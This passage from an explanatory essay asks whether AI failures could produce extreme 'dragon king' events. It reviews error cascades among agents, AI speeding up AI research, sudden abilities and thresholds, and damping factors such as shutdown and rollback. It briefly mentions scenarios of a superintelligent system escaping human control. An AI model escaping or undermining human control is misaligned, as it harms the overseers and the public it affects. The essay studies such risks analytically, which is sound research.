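Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found that errors spread much more widely. They planted an error in several arrangements of agents and counted an agent as affected if it repeated or relied on the error. The error affected all the agents when they were arranged around a hub, 98% in a decentralized network and 92% in a layered chain.

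In their model, if all agents have the same number of links, an error grows at first when the number of links times the chance that a link passes it on is greater than the chance that an agent drops it. For the decentralized network, they estimated a 37% chance per round of passing an error on and a 2.5% chance of dropping it, so even one link per agent would be enough for an error to grow at first.

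But in 500 experiments for *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported claims decreased when models from different developers revised each other's answers in turn. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so revision also removed or distorted some correct content.

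The results are compatible because the researchers studied different kinds of error. Jamshidi and colleagues measured the mistakes that models make on their own, which a different model may well correct. Xie and colleagues tracked one error chosen in advance, which agents have little reason to question if they treat earlier messages as established facts. Whether errors grow in real deployments probably depends on how often agents check claims against something outside the conversation.

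Checking is also the most obvious way to weaken this mechanism. Xie and colleagues built an add-on that traces where claims came from and intervenes when an error starts to spread. The add-on kept the planted error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. Limiting communication can also help. Niu and colleagues show that if each agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its contacts, adding contacts does not raise the branching ratio. But agents make fewer mistakes when they compare independent answers, so the network that best contains errors may also lead agents to make more of them.

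None of these experiments can show a dragon king. In a group of three or six agents, the largest possible cascade is only a few times the size of the smallest, so the distribution has no tail that an extreme event could exceed.

### AI systems that help build AI systems

Developers use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of systems. This is a positive feedback loop, but whether it produces faster-than-exponential growth depends on δ in the growth equation dX/dt = aX^(1+δ).

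Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to capability X, but improvements become harder to find, so the percentage gain from a given effort falls as X^(-h). The percentage growth rate is then proportional to X^(1-h), so δ = 1 − h. If h is below 1, growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity. If h is 1, growth is exponential, and if h is above 1, growth is slower than exponential. Estimating h is difficult because computing power, research staff and help from AI have all grown at the same time.

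Any step that AI cannot speed up limits the feedback. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and the remaining 10% took as long as before, research would be only ten times faster. Large training runs, chip production and physical experiments are plausible bottlenecks.

Another difficulty for the dragon-king argument is that this feedback amplifies capability rather than the severity of failures. Faster progress could make failures worse by leaving less time for testing, but it would tend to make many failures larger together, shifting the whole distribution over time. It would produce a dragon king only if the acceleration itself ended in one enormous failure or strengthened another amplifier.

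Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slower kind of feedback, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost trust in institutions could weaken society until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Most discussions of AI catastrophe instead imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles Sornette's mixed crises, in which a long internal build-up precedes an outside trigger. The account is coherent, but Kasirzadeh supports it with reasoning about systems and does not measure how strongly one harm increases another.

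### Sudden abilities and thresholds

A system could also become dangerous abruptly if some ability appeared all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models performed no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

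Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the symbols are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one symbol right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model that improves steadily on single symbols seems useless for a long time and then suddenly capable. This argument is persuasive about test scores, but it does not rule out a sudden rise in harm, because some harms are also all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that needs ten successful steps may achieve nothing with nine. The argument does suggest that a developer can see such a rise coming by measuring success on each step separately.

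Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps between stable states. A control variable λ, such as computing power or the system's degree of autonomy, fluctuates at random. There is no loss until λ exceeds a critical value λ_c, when the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss. Perrier argues that the chance of crossing this threshold determines the tail of the distribution of losses.

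The argument relies on the assumption that the loss becomes infinite as λ approaches λ_c from above. If the loss grows as (λ − λ_c)^(-m), it is larger than x only when λ exceeds λ_c by less than an amount proportional to x^(-1/m). The probability of exceeding x then follows a power law with α = 1/m, which is an ordinary heavy tail without dragon kings.

Perrier's own example does not satisfy the assumption. It uses the potential x³ − λx, whose stable state is at x = √(λ/3). This value is zero at the threshold and grows gradually as λ increases, so crossing the threshold slightly causes a small loss. The model also uses no data, and Perrier leaves open what λ would be in a real system.

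A threshold could still produce dragon kings if every crossing caused a loss of roughly the same large size. These losses would then form a separate cluster above the smaller ones. The transition to agreement that De Marzo and colleagues measured does not work this way, because the majority grows smoothly from zero as β rises above 1.

### What would damp a failure

Organizations combine models with different instructions, tools and checks, and in the phase diagram, such heterogeneity makes synchronization less likely. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using models from different suppliers provides only part of this protection. Differences in what the systems are allowed to do may matter more, because a shared error does little damage in a system that cannot act on it.

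People also slow AI's effects by taking time to adopt it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly those effects occur. Slow adoption gives people time to learn from small failures while few systems are exposed. It protects less once a system is widely used, as with CrowdStrike's program, which was already running on millions of computers.

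Individual people may resist too, at least at first. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI. They became less reluctant when agents made up a large share of the group.

Shutdown and rollback work best when people can respond faster than the failure grows. If people respond after 78 minutes, a failure that doubles in size every day will have grown only 4%, while one that doubles every ten minutes will have grown about 220-fold. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it from all its users at once, but nobody can recall model weights that others have already downloaded.

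Finally, AI failures may have a heavy tail without any special amplifier. Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents, is an example, though of attention rather than harm. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports heavy-tailed engagement and power-law patterns like those in human online communities. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined 12 days of activity and found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one account gets them all. It attributes this partly to the usual tendency of popular accounts to become more popular, which can take days among agents instead of months. Such feedback can produce an ordinary power law without dragon kings.

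A catastrophe may not need feedback between AI systems either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes linear causal chains from those with feedback and cascades, and classifies the use of AI to build biological weapons as linear. In that scenario a person misuses one capable model, and the severity comes from the weapon. An AI disaster could therefore be enormous even if all the mechanisms in this section were weak.

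### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

Each mechanism predicts something that researchers or developers could check.

| Mechanism | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models | Unrelated users fail within hours because of one flaw, and these failures form a cluster above the tail of single-user failures | Errors that match on exams turn out to be nearly independent in real use |
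| Coupling between agents | Agents respond to each other more strongly before large failures than before small ones | Agreement disappears when agents run different models or have competing goals |
| Spreading errors | The branching ratio in deployed systems sometimes rises above 1, and large failures occur mainly at those times | Errors die out once agents check claims against outside evidence |
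| AI that builds AI | The percentage rate of progress rises with capability while computing power and staff stay constant | Progress settles at the pace of steps that AI cannot speed up |
| Thresholds | An ability jumps even when researchers score each step separately, and failures of similar size follow | Performance on the separate steps improves smoothly |

Researchers could run some of these tests without waiting for an accident. They could run thousands of simulated agents in an isolated environment, vary how many share a model or how closely they are linked, much as Osorio and colleagues varied the drug dose in rats, and record the size of every failure. If a separate group of very large failures appeared only when the coupling was strong, that would be the first experimental evidence of dragon kings in AI systems, provided the researchers had chosen the measure of severity and the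 null model in advance.
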